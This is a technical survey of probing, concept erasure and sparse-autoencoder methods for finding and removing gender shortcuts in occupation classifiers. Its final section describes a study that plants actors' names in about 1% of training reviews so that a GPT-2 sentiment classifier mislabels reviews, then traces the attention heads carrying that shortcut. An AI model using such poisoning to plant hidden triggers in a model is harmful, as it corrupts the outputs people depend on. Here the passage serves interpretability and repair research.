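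## What does a probe show, and does erasing what it finds help?

Counterfactual edits change a text and record what happens to the output. A probe instead shows what a small classifier can read from the representations in between, such as the gender of a biography's subject. Building one takes four steps:

1. Freeze the model.
2. Run the biographies through it and save one vector for each. With BERT and RoBERTa, this is usually the final vector of a special token at the start of the text, which is also what the output layer of an occupation classifier receives.
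3. Train a small classifier to predict gender from these vectors.
4. Test it on biographies that it has not seen.

If the probe predicts gender well, gender can be read from the representations. The same steps work on both pre-trained and fine-tuned models, so probes can show how fine-tuning changes what can be read.

A probe's high score means little without controls. For example, the probe may guess gender from occupation. Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) calculate in *TaCo* that occupation alone predicts gender in the Bias in Bios data with 62% accuracy. Testing on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation removes this advantage. A second control is to probe a model with the same architecture but random weights, because even random layers pass on some information about which words a text contains. A third is to replace the true labels with random ones, to see how much the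 probe can memorise.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe on the lowest layer, which encodes each word without its context, was right 93.7% of the time. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, and the same kind of probe, trained to predict these tags, was right 96.3% of the time. Judging by accuracy, one would conclude that ELMo encodes random tags better than real ones.

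The probe needed much more effort to learn the random tags. A description-length probe, the kind that Lovering and colleagues used for extractability, measures that effort. Suppose two people both have the vectors, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both people train a new probe on everything sent so far:

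L = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Here K is the number of possible labels and t₁ the size of the first block, which the sender has to transmit without a probe. The compression score compares this total with the cost of sending all n labels without any probe:

Compression = n × log₂ K / L

For an invented example, take 1,000 biographies and two genders, so that each label costs one bit without a probe. The table shows the total bits for each block with two different models:

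| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 100 labels | 40 | 90 |
| Next 200 | 200 labels | 40 | 140 |
| Last 600 | 400 labels | 60 | 180 |
| Total | | 240 | 510 |

The compression is 1,000/240 = 4.2 for model A and 1,000/510 = 2.0 for model B. A compression of 1 means that the vectors did not help. With all 1,000 labels, both probes might be equally accurate, but gender is easier to read from model A because its probe needs fewer examples.

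In ELMo's lowest layer, the real tags took 173 kilobits and the random ones 302, so description length produced a sensible result where accuracy did not. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy produced the wrong result for eight of them and description length for none. Description length also separated a trained model from a random one more clearly. Replacing ELMo's upper layers with random ones lowered a probe's accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but raised the description length from 192 to 294 kilobits. Description-length probes are still in use, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

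### Superficial debiasing

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, used compression to check whether reducing a classifier's bias also changes its representations. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from the biographies, using four versions of the training data:

- the original biographies
- scrubbed biographies, without first names and words such as "she" and "husband"
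- a subsampled set, from which they discarded biographies until each occupation had as many women as men
- an oversampled set, in which they repeated biographies of the rarer gender instead

They trained ten classifiers on each version and probed them on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. They measured downstream bias by correlating each occupation's true-positive-rate gap with its share of women. Finally, they froze each fine-tuned model and replaced its output layer with a new one trained on the original biographies.

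| Model | Compression of gender | Bias, first output layer | Bias, retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 5.61 | – | – |
| Pre-trained only | 10.12 | – | – |
| Original data | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampling | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampling | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbing | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling reduced the bias far more than the other methods, but gender could still be read from the representations almost as well as before, and most of the bias returned with the new output layer. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. The first output layer had learned from balanced data to rely less on gender, but the representations still contained gender, so the new layer could use it.

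To confirm that the output layer can do this alone, they trained one on subsampled data on top of a RoBERTa model they had not fine-tuned. The correlation fell to 0.15, although the representations could not have changed. This matters if someone reuses the model for another task believing it is free of gender bias, but it need not worry a developer who keeps the classifier as it is.

Subsampling succeeded, but Steed and colleagues found that balancing the biographies changed the biases very little, possibly because only the subsampled biographies contained pronouns. Balanced data may teach a classifier to ignore "she" but not the many weaker proxy words.

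Compression is a less reliable measure of bias than of how easily gender can be read. Scrubbing made gender hardest to read, but the correlation was still 0.70, and after retraining it was no lower than with subsampling. Retraining also did not bring back every kind of bias. One measure compares the true occupations of the men and women whom a classifier assigns to the same job. On this measure, the subsampled models rose only from 1.22 to 1.32, while models trained on the original data scored 9.70. Across all the classifiers, compression explained 5% of the variation in the correlation measure before retraining and 30% afterwards. The 30% figure is based on only four kinds of training data.

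The control with random weights also limits what we can conclude about pre-training from these scores. With random weights, the model scored 5.61, probably because a pronoun in the text affects the final vector whatever the weights are. Pre-training raised the score to 10.12, so it made gender easier for the probe to detect. But the probe tested only for gender, not for an association between women and nursing.

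In a second task, Orgad and colleagues tested for the association itself. They hid the pronouns in WinoBias sentences and probed the representations of job titles for each job's stereotypical gender, testing the probe on jobs it had not seen. The compression score was 0.96 for the pre-trained model and 1.98 after fine-tuning on coreference resolution, so the probe could detect the stereotypes only after fine-tuning. The pre-trained model might still contain them, since WinoBias has few occupations for a probe to learn from. In this task, compression followed downstream bias much more closely, explaining 82% of the variation in the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

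### Testing whether a model uses what a probe can read

A probe can find information that a classifier does not use. For example, if the classifier's weight on gender is zero, a probe may still predict gender perfectly from the same vector. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses information by erasing it and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does not, the model probably did not need the information at that point.

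They tested this on BERT's ability to predict words, erasing grammatical properties from its final representations. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random. The figures are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
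| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe identified where phrases begin fairly accurately, but erasing this information did no harm, so BERT apparently did not use it in this layer. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT relied on a property. Erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage, which shows why the random control is necessary.

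Erasure can also remove other properties that correlate with the intended one. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final step. Word prediction recovered when they restored part of speech, but only to 73.8% when they restored grammatical relations, so erasing those relations had removed other information too. The researchers caution against reading the results as straightforwardly causal.

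The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) repeated the part-of-speech test at each layer of BERT with a method that removes 17 dimensions instead of 360. The largest effect moved from layer 6 to layer 11. When they erased part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with their method and to 3.24 with an older one, while random erasure had no effect. With only the older method, they would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

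### How to erase gender from a representation

#### Iterative nullspace projection

The method that Elazar and colleagues used, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear probe for gender, whose weights form a vector w, and then removes the part of every representation x that lies along w:

x_new = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] × w

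That probe now gives every text the same score. A new probe can usually still predict gender from another direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the more common gender.

On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. But a small neural network trained on the altered vectors still reached 85%, and Ravfogel and colleagues state that INLP protects only against linear classifiers. Removing ten learned directions lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten that people had chosen from pairs such as "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7%. Much of the gender information therefore lies outside the directions given by obvious word pairs.

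#### LEACE

LEACE (Belrose et al.) replaces the repeated training with a single formula. It relies on a proof that linear classifiers trained with the usual convex losses cannot predict gender if, and only if, men and women have the same average representation. The "if" half holds because a linear classifier's average score for each group is the score it gives that group's average representation. When those representations are equal, both groups get the same average score. With a convex loss, spreading scores around that average never reduces the expected loss, so no linear classifier can beat one that gives everyone the same score.

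Many edits would make the two averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the representations least. For two genders, the formula reduces to

x_new = x − d × [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d]

where d is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. The fraction is an estimate of where a text lies between the two genders, and the formula moves the text back along d by that amount. It removes just one dimension.

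#### TaCo

Jourdan and colleagues designed TaCo to hide gender from non-linear classifiers as well. It has three steps:

1. Summarise the model's final representations by 20 components, which the researchers call concepts.
2. Train one small neural network to predict gender and use another classifier for occupation. Vary each concept and measure how much each prediction changes.
3. Delete the concepts that matter most for gender relative to occupation, and train a new occupation classifier on the rest.

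In RoBERTa, the top concept for deletion responded to words such as "she" and "his", and had an importance of 32% for gender and 5% for occupation. Another concept, with an importance of 16% for gender and 12% for occupation, reflected occupations with a strong gender imbalance, such as dietitian and software engineer. Deleting it would therefore remove information about both gender and occupation.

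#### Results on the biographies

The gap in the table is the root mean square of the true-positive-rate gaps across occupations. All results are for BERT representations. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) tests SAL, which removes the directions that vary most strongly with gender.

| Method | Occupation accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| INLP (Ravfogel and colleagues) | 80.9 → 75.2 | 0.184 → 0.095 |
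| INLP (Shao and colleagues) | 79 → 68 | 0.20 → 0.08 |
| SAL (Shao and colleagues) | 79 → 79 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| LEACE (Belrose and colleagues) | 79.3 → 77.3 | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, occupation classifier refitted | 79.3 → 78.1 | 0.198 → 0.158 |

INLP reduced the gap by about half or more, but lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. LEACE seemed to reduce the gap as much with a loss of 2 points, but refitting the occupation classifier to the erased representations undid about two thirds of that reduction, even though a linear probe for gender performed no better than chance. Bias returned in a similar way in the experiment by Orgad and colleagues. SAL barely changed the gap. Hiding gender from linear probes is evidently not enough to make an occupation classifier treat men and women alike.

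Jourdan and colleagues compared TaCo with INLP and LEACE on RoBERTa, DistilBERT, DeBERTa and T5. LEACE hid gender from linear classifiers, but a two-layer network could still recover it. TaCo reduced that network's accuracy much further, with little loss in occupation accuracy. They argue that no model can recover what TaCo deletes, but this applies only to the deleted concepts, and the remaining ones may also contain gender information. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right concepts, because TaCo first reduces 768 dimensions (512 in T5) to 20, which alone could hide some gender information.

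Erasing gender completely would be undesirable. If occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy, a representation from which nobody can predict gender better than chance must have lost some information about occupation. Removing gendered words from the text is no substitute for erasing gender from the representation. When Jourdan and colleagues replaced first names and explicit gender words with neutral ones, a RoBERTa model trained to predict gender still reached 90% accuracy, compared with 99% on the original biographies.

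### Does the probe find gender or something that correlates with it?

INLP assumes that a gender probe's weights point in the direction of gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even under very favourable conditions. They suppose that gender and occupation occupy separate parts of the representation, and that the gender part alone separates men from women perfectly, so using occupation can't make the probe more accurate. But if occupation also predicts the correct gender for the people closest to the boundary, using it increases the margin, so training gives it some weight, as with the correlated features in the earlier example.

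Removing this slanted direction mixes the two features. Suppose an occupation classifier labels someone a professor if the first number in their vector is positive and a nurse if it is negative. It ignores the second number, which is 1 for men and −1 for women. Most professors in the data are men, so the gender probe has weights of 0.6 for occupation and 0.8 for gender. One round of INLP then has this effect on two professors with identical occupation features:

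| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male professor | (0.5, 1) | (−0.16, 0.12) |
| Female professor | (0.5, −1) | (0.8, −0.6) |

The classifier was fair and recognised both professors before the erasure, but now it labels the man a nurse. A second round would remove the only remaining dimension, and with it all information about occupation. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that each round shrinks the representation as long as the new probe finds a new informative direction, so enough rounds can destroy the whole representation.

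The same argument applies to amnesic probing. In the example, accuracy falls after the erasure, which would wrongly suggest that the classifier had used gender. Erasing random directions is an imperfect control, because it is unlikely to damage occupation features as much as erasing the directions found by a probe that has learned to use those features.

Kumar and colleagues tested the argument on an artificial task and on real texts, including MNLI sentence pairs and tweets. As the correlation between the task and the attribute increased, INLP removed more of the information needed for the task, until the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. When a classifier did not already use the attribute, INLP made it either use the attribute or lose accuracy. They also tested adversarial training, in which a model learns to do its task while making a probe fail. On most datasets, this left about as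 much of the attribute in the representations as ordinary training did.

Earlier results from Ravfogel and colleagues show a similar pattern. They classified the sentiment of tweets in African American and Standard American English, and used INLP to remove information about the variety of English. When the two varieties were equally common among happy tweets, this lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Losing the variety of English as a clue to sentiment should have lowered accuracy only to about 76%, so the further drop suggests that INLP also removed information about sentiment.

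### Smaller erasures and their limits

One response is to avoid long sequences of trained probes. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction between the male and female averages from word vectors. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) keeps repeated projections but uses a non-linear probe, which avoids reducing the number of dimensions. LEACE needs no trained probe, and Belrose and colleagues present its small edit as a response to the collateral damage that Kumar and colleagues found.

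A small edit can still mix gender with occupation if the two correlate. Return to vectors with two numbers, where the first is 1 for professors and −1 for nurses, and the second is 1 for men and −1 for women. Suppose that three quarters of the men are professors and three quarters of the women are nurses. The average man is then (0.5, 1) and the average woman (−0.5, −1), so the difference between them includes occupation. The LEACE formula sets the second number to zero and subtracts half of it from the first:

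| Person | First number before | First number after |
|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 1 | 0.5 |
| Female professor | 1 | 1.5 |
| Male nurse | −1 | −1.5 |
| Female nurse | −1 | −0.5 |

Both genders now average zero, as the method guarantees. But among professors alone, or nurses alone, the first number predicts gender perfectly. An occupation classifier would be more confident about female professors than about male ones, which reverses the usual bias. The guarantee also covers a classifier's training loss but not its accuracy. Labeling everyone with a positive number a man would be right 75% of the time, because most of the professors are men.

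*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes hiding an attribute across a whole dataset from hiding it within each class of the task. Only the second matches the true-positive-rate gap, which compares men and women in the same occupation. This may be why so much of the gap returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier. It may also help explain why INLP reduced the gap further, since Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their probes on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. A newer method, SPLINCE, preserves the relationship between the representation and the task label while hiding the attribute from linear classifiers. This addresses the damage to the task, but SPLINCE still guarantees only that the attribute is hidden across the whole dataset.

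In the two-number example, hiding gender within each occupation is easy because men and women in the same occupation differ only in the second number, which can be deleted without losing any information about occupation. Gender could still be predicted from occupation with 75% accuracy, but an occupation classifier needs the information that makes this possible. With the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios, the average difference between men and women could point in a different direction for each occupation, so a linear method might have to remove up to 28 directions instead of one.

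## Can internal features expose a shortcut nobody was looking for?

To train a probe or erase a concept, developers have to choose an attribute in advance and label texts for it. A developer who never thought of gender would not train a gender probe. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features without using labels, and people work out afterwards what each feature responds to. If the features behind an occupation classifier's decisions respond to pronouns, a developer could discover the shortcut without having suspected it.

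### Splitting a model's activity into features

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of neurons and sparse autoencoder features from 0 to 100. Among those that most influenced an occupation classifier, neurons averaged 36.0 and features 81.5. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, so many features are still hard to interpret.

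A sparse autoencoder rewrites each of the model's internal vectors x as a sum:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) × vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ, and fᵢ(x) is its activity for this particular vector. The constant b is the same for every vector, and ε(x) is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖ + λ × Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

where x̂ is the reconstruction without the error. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder describes each vector with as few features as it can. It has many more features than the vector has dimensions, which allows it to give separate features to patterns that share neurons in the model.

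Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using about 2 billion tokens from the Pile, its pre-training corpus. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features. The autoencoders failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variance in the model's activity, so a person reading the features cannot see anything encoded only in that part.

### Estimating what a feature contributes

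A feature may be active without affecting the classifier's decision. To measure its effect, one sets its activity to zero, leaves everything else as it was, and checks how much the classifier's loss changes:

effect of feature i = m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x)

Here m is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. A positive effect means the feature had been raising p.

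Running the model again for every feature would take too long, because the classifier in this study depended on 16 autoencoders with over half a million features in total. The gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once:

estimated effect = −fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ

An invented biography of a nurse shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose three features add 1.8, 1.5 and 0.2 to the score for "nurse". The total, 3.5, corresponds to a probability of 97%.

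| Feature | Contribution to score | True effect on loss | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female pronouns | 1.8 | 0.138 | 0.053 |
| Nursing vocabulary | 1.5 | 0.097 | 0.044 |
| Family words | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The estimate is too low for the two large contributions because the classifier is already so confident that a small change in its score hardly matters. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the feature's real activity and zero, as integrated gradients does for words. Averaging made the estimate more accurate, especially in the model's early layers.

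### The SHIFT experiment

Marks and colleagues used these estimates in a method called SHIFT, which has four steps:

1. Estimate each feature's effect on the classifier's loss, using its own training examples, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect these features and decide which ones are relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
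4. If necessary, retrain the output layer on the same examples.

The researchers tested the method on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using the Bias in Bios biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. To build the classifier, they froze Pythia-70M, averaged its representations over each biography and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

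The first step produced 67 features. To interpret them, the researchers looked at the passages in the Pile where each feature was most active, and at the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers removed it. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

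The table shows results on the balanced test set, in percent. "Gender" is how often the classifier's predictions match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A perfect occupation classifier would score 50% on this measure.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, output layer retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
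| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Because the four groups are equally large, average accuracy can also be calculated separately for people who fitted the training pattern and people who did not. It rose from about 24% to 84% for male nurses and female professors, who did not fit the pattern, and fell from 99% to 92% for male professors and female nurses, who did. Retraining brought the two figures to about 91% and 95%, respectively.

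#### Why SHIFT needed no balanced labels

The labels for gender and profession are identical in the training data, so analysing them cannot separate the two. A gender probe trained on this data would also be a profession probe. Invariant risk minimisation requires the link between gender and profession to vary, and training a new output layer in the usual way requires examples where the link does not hold.

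SHIFT gets the missing information from general text and human judgement. When a feature responds to "she" across many kinds of text, a person can recognise it as a gender feature, even if every "she" in the training biographies refers to a nurse. The researchers used the balanced biographies only to evaluate the method and produce the comparisons in the table. Retraining on the original biographies was safe because the classifier had little gender information left to use.

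The experiment also helps to show where the shortcut came from. Pythia was frozen and the autoencoders were trained on its pre-training corpus, so the gender features existed before anyone trained the classifier. As in the experiments with a frozen DistilBERT, the classifier then learned from the labelled biographies to predict professions using this gender information.

#### What a tiny model and an extreme dataset leave open

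Marks and colleagues describe SHIFT as a method for removing unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are. Their experiment does not quite test this, because they built the gender shortcut into the data and so already knew about it when they judged the features. A stricter test would give the features to people who knew only that the task was to recognise professors and nurses.

The shortcut was also unusually easy to find because gender predicted the label perfectly and most of the influential features were irrelevant to the task. In ordinary biographies, gender would have a weaker influence, and its features might fall below the threshold for inspection. With 28 occupations, a reviewer would also find it harder to judge features for ambiguous proxy words such as "women".

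Model size matters because a larger model may encode professions better. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained similar classifiers on Pythia-70M and on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters, again using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, the Pythia classifier matched gender 77% of the time and profession 72%, while the Gemma classifier matched gender 64% of the time and profession 86%. These results are consistent with the larger model encoding profession more strongly relative to gender. But they also depended on training settings such as batch size, and a later study found that a classifier built on the same Gemma model relied more on gender.

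### Turning SHIFT into a benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT to compare autoencoders. Their score is the share of the lost accuracy that switching off features restores:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For the original SHIFT experiment before retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. A score of 1 would mean the classifier did as well as one trained on balanced data.

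To replace the human reviewer, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the texts that activate each feature and rate how closely the feature relates to gender and to each profession. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with human ones, and it sometimes missed a connection. A simpler version skips the ratings and removes the features that contribute most to a gender probe. The scores from the two versions correlated at 0.81.

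The simpler version requires gender labels, so it measures how well an autoencoder isolates a known attribute, not whether anyone would discover an unknown one. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still uses this version, but without retraining the classifier, and adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error back so that only the selected features change.

#### Better autoencoders

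The choice of autoencoder has a large effect. With Pythia-70M, Karvonen and colleagues raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90% using a single TopK autoencoder, which enforces sparsity by keeping only the most active features. In their comparison, the 16 standard autoencoders from the original experiment reached 88%.

Autoencoders with more features can perform worse. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 autoencoders, mostly by switching off 20 features at a time. For most designs, the score fell as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, even after the researchers accounted for removing a smaller fraction of the features. They suspect that larger autoencoders split a general concept into many narrow ones. A feature for women might become separate features for mothers, actresses and female first names, and removing a few would leave the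 rest. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features together, usually improved with size. They had a clear advantage on Gemma-2-2B but not on the smaller Pythia-160M.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M. In "naive bagging", the eight differ only in their random starting weights. In "boosting", each one learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. The researchers compared both with a single autoencoder that had as many features as all eight together. These are the scores after they removed 20 gender features:

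| Professions | Single large autoencoder | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect, journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney, teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

Boosting had the highest average for every pair, but even its best score meant restoring less than 7% of the lost accuracy. Bagging probably did worst because several autoencoders learned near-copies of the same gender feature, so removing 20 features left other copies active. The scores are far below SHIFT's 0.86, but Gadgil and colleagues worked under harder conditions. They used autoencoders for only one layer, trained each on 100 million tokens instead of 2 billion, and removed fewer features.

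Another option is to adapt the autoencoders to the texts that the classifier will process. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used five biographies to find similar passages in the Pile, then trained the autoencoders further on 8 million tokens of this text. When they used SHIFT to correct the professor-nurse classifier, worst-group accuracy was 12.5% higher than with general autoencoders. However, they used balanced labels to choose the features, so this experiment did not test human judgement either.

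### CircuitLasso and larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, developed a faster way to select features for inspection. Their method, CircuitLasso, fits a regression that predicts the label y from the features z at one layer:

minimise prediction loss(y, a · z) + λ × Σᵢ |aᵢ|

The penalty sets most of the weights aᵢ to zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest weights and switches off those related to gender. CircuitLasso needs no gradients through the language model, and on Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting human inspection.

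Yin and colleagues repeated the professor-nurse experiment on three models. The table gives the percentage of correct professions on balanced data:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
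| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

Switching off features without retraining helped the Gemma classifiers much less than the Pythia one, although it removed most of their dependence on gender. For Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT reduced the share of predictions that matched gender from 79.5% to 51.6%, but the classifier was still right only 43.7% of the time on one of the four groups. Retraining the output layer raised overall accuracy to 94.2%, so the information about professions must have survived. The old output layer was evidently no longer suited to representations without the gender features.

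The concept bottleneck is a simpler alternative that needs neither an autoencoder nor balanced labels. Marks and colleagues tested a version that gives the classifier only the similarity between a biography and 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". In the Gemma models, this worked much better than switching off features without retraining, and came within about 1 to 5 points of the retrained versions. A developer who can list keywords relevant to the task may therefore be able to avoid a shortcut without identifying it. The list would be harder to write for 28 occupations, and some keywords may themselves be associated with gender.

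When several features carry the same information, CircuitLasso's penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, so a reviewer may see only some of the gender features. A retrained classifier could then start using the ones the reviewer missed. This hardly happened here, as the retrained classifiers' predictions matched gender only 50.5% to 52.8% of the time.

### Sparse features, plain probes and neurons

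Sparse features have no clear advantage over ordinary probes when the attribute to look for is already known. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trains both kinds of classifier on ordinary examples and tests them on eight datasets of altered texts, some in another language and others with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Classifiers built on sparse features should cope better with such changes if those features capture concepts more cleanly, but logistic regression on the model's original activations generalised better. Karvonen and colleagues also report in *SAEBench* that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of its tasks. The case for using sparse features to detect shortcuts therefore rests mainly on their ability to suggest attributes that nobody has named.

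Another objection is that stereotypes may be too widely distributed inside a model to remove by switching off a few components. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) tested this with individual neurons rather than sparse features. The study used StereoSet, in which each sentence has a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated version. For each neuron in GPT-2 Small, D'Souza divided the activity for the stereotypical word by the activity for each of the other two words, then averaged the two ratios.

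Switching off the neurons with the highest ratios, one at a time, had almost no effect. D'Souza writes that none reduced the likelihood of a stereotypical completion by more than 2.38%, but the largest reduction in the results table is 0.71%. The average reduction was 0.03% or less, and between 41% and 51% of the interventions made the stereotype more likely. This is weak evidence that the stereotype is stored across many neurons, because the ratio can be a poor way to select neurons. Some ratios exceeded 700,000, presumably because the activity for a comparison word was close to zero, and such a neuron may not respond strongly to the stereotype.

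A second experiment avoided this problem. D'Souza trained a probe to recognise stereotypical sentences from the activity of attention heads, then identified the neurons it relied on most. Removing about 5% of the neurons from the probe's input reduced its accuracy to chance. But switching off the most important neurons in the language models themselves barely changed their preferences. GPT-2 Small preferred the stereotypical sentence in 55.97% of cases before and 55.85% after. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 58.22% and 57.68%. D'Souza suggests that the models carry the same information along many parallel paths.

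This is compatible with the success of SHIFT, which switched off 55 features together. D'Souza expects sparse features to have larger effects than neurons, and the comparison by Marks and colleagues supports this for gender in an occupation classifier. None of these studies tested whether removing sparse features also weakens stereotypes in a model's completions.

### How attention heads process a planted name

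Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the components that carry a shortcut to the output, rather than dividing a model's activity into features. They used their GPT-2 sentiment classifier with planted actors' names, one linked to positive reviews and one to negative ones. Planting names in just 1% of the training reviews was enough to make the classifier mislabel every test review that paired a name with the opposite opinion. Accuracy on such reviews still fell by 4 points when a name appeared in only about 0.1% of the training reviews and with its usual opinion in only 80% of those.

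To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching:

1. Run the classifier on a review that contains the planted name.
2. Run it again with a random name of the same length and gender, and save the output of every component.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one component's output with the saved one, and measure how far the scores for the two labels move apart or together.

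The largest changes came from a few attention heads in the last layers, especially one in the final layer. The researchers call them label heads because their output directly favours one label. These heads depended mainly on the first feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately and seems to add information about the name. The heads then copy this information to the end of the prompt, where the classifier chooses a label.

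GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its representation of a name cannot contain information about the words that follow. If a review names an actor and then says that the writer fell asleep, the representation of the name already contains evidence for "positive" before the model reaches the complaint. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision, although the classifier actually decides at the end of the prompt, where information from the whole review is available. The label heads still give the name too much influence.

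The heads explain only part of the shortcut. When the researchers inserted just the activity along this path into positive reviews with a random name, accuracy fell by 11.0 points, a little over half of the 19.5-point drop from inserting the negatively associated name itself.

#### Using the heads for detection and repair

Head-based token attribution (HTA) turns this account into a score for each word. It selects the heads whose output strongly favours either label, and then calculates

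HTA(i) = Σ_heads attention(i) × D(xᵢ × W)

Here attention(i) is how much the head attends to word i from the end of the prompt, xᵢ is the word's representation just before the head, and W is the matrix the head applies to xᵢ. D converts the result into the difference between the scores for the two labels. A word scores highly if the head attends to it and the information copied from it favours one label.

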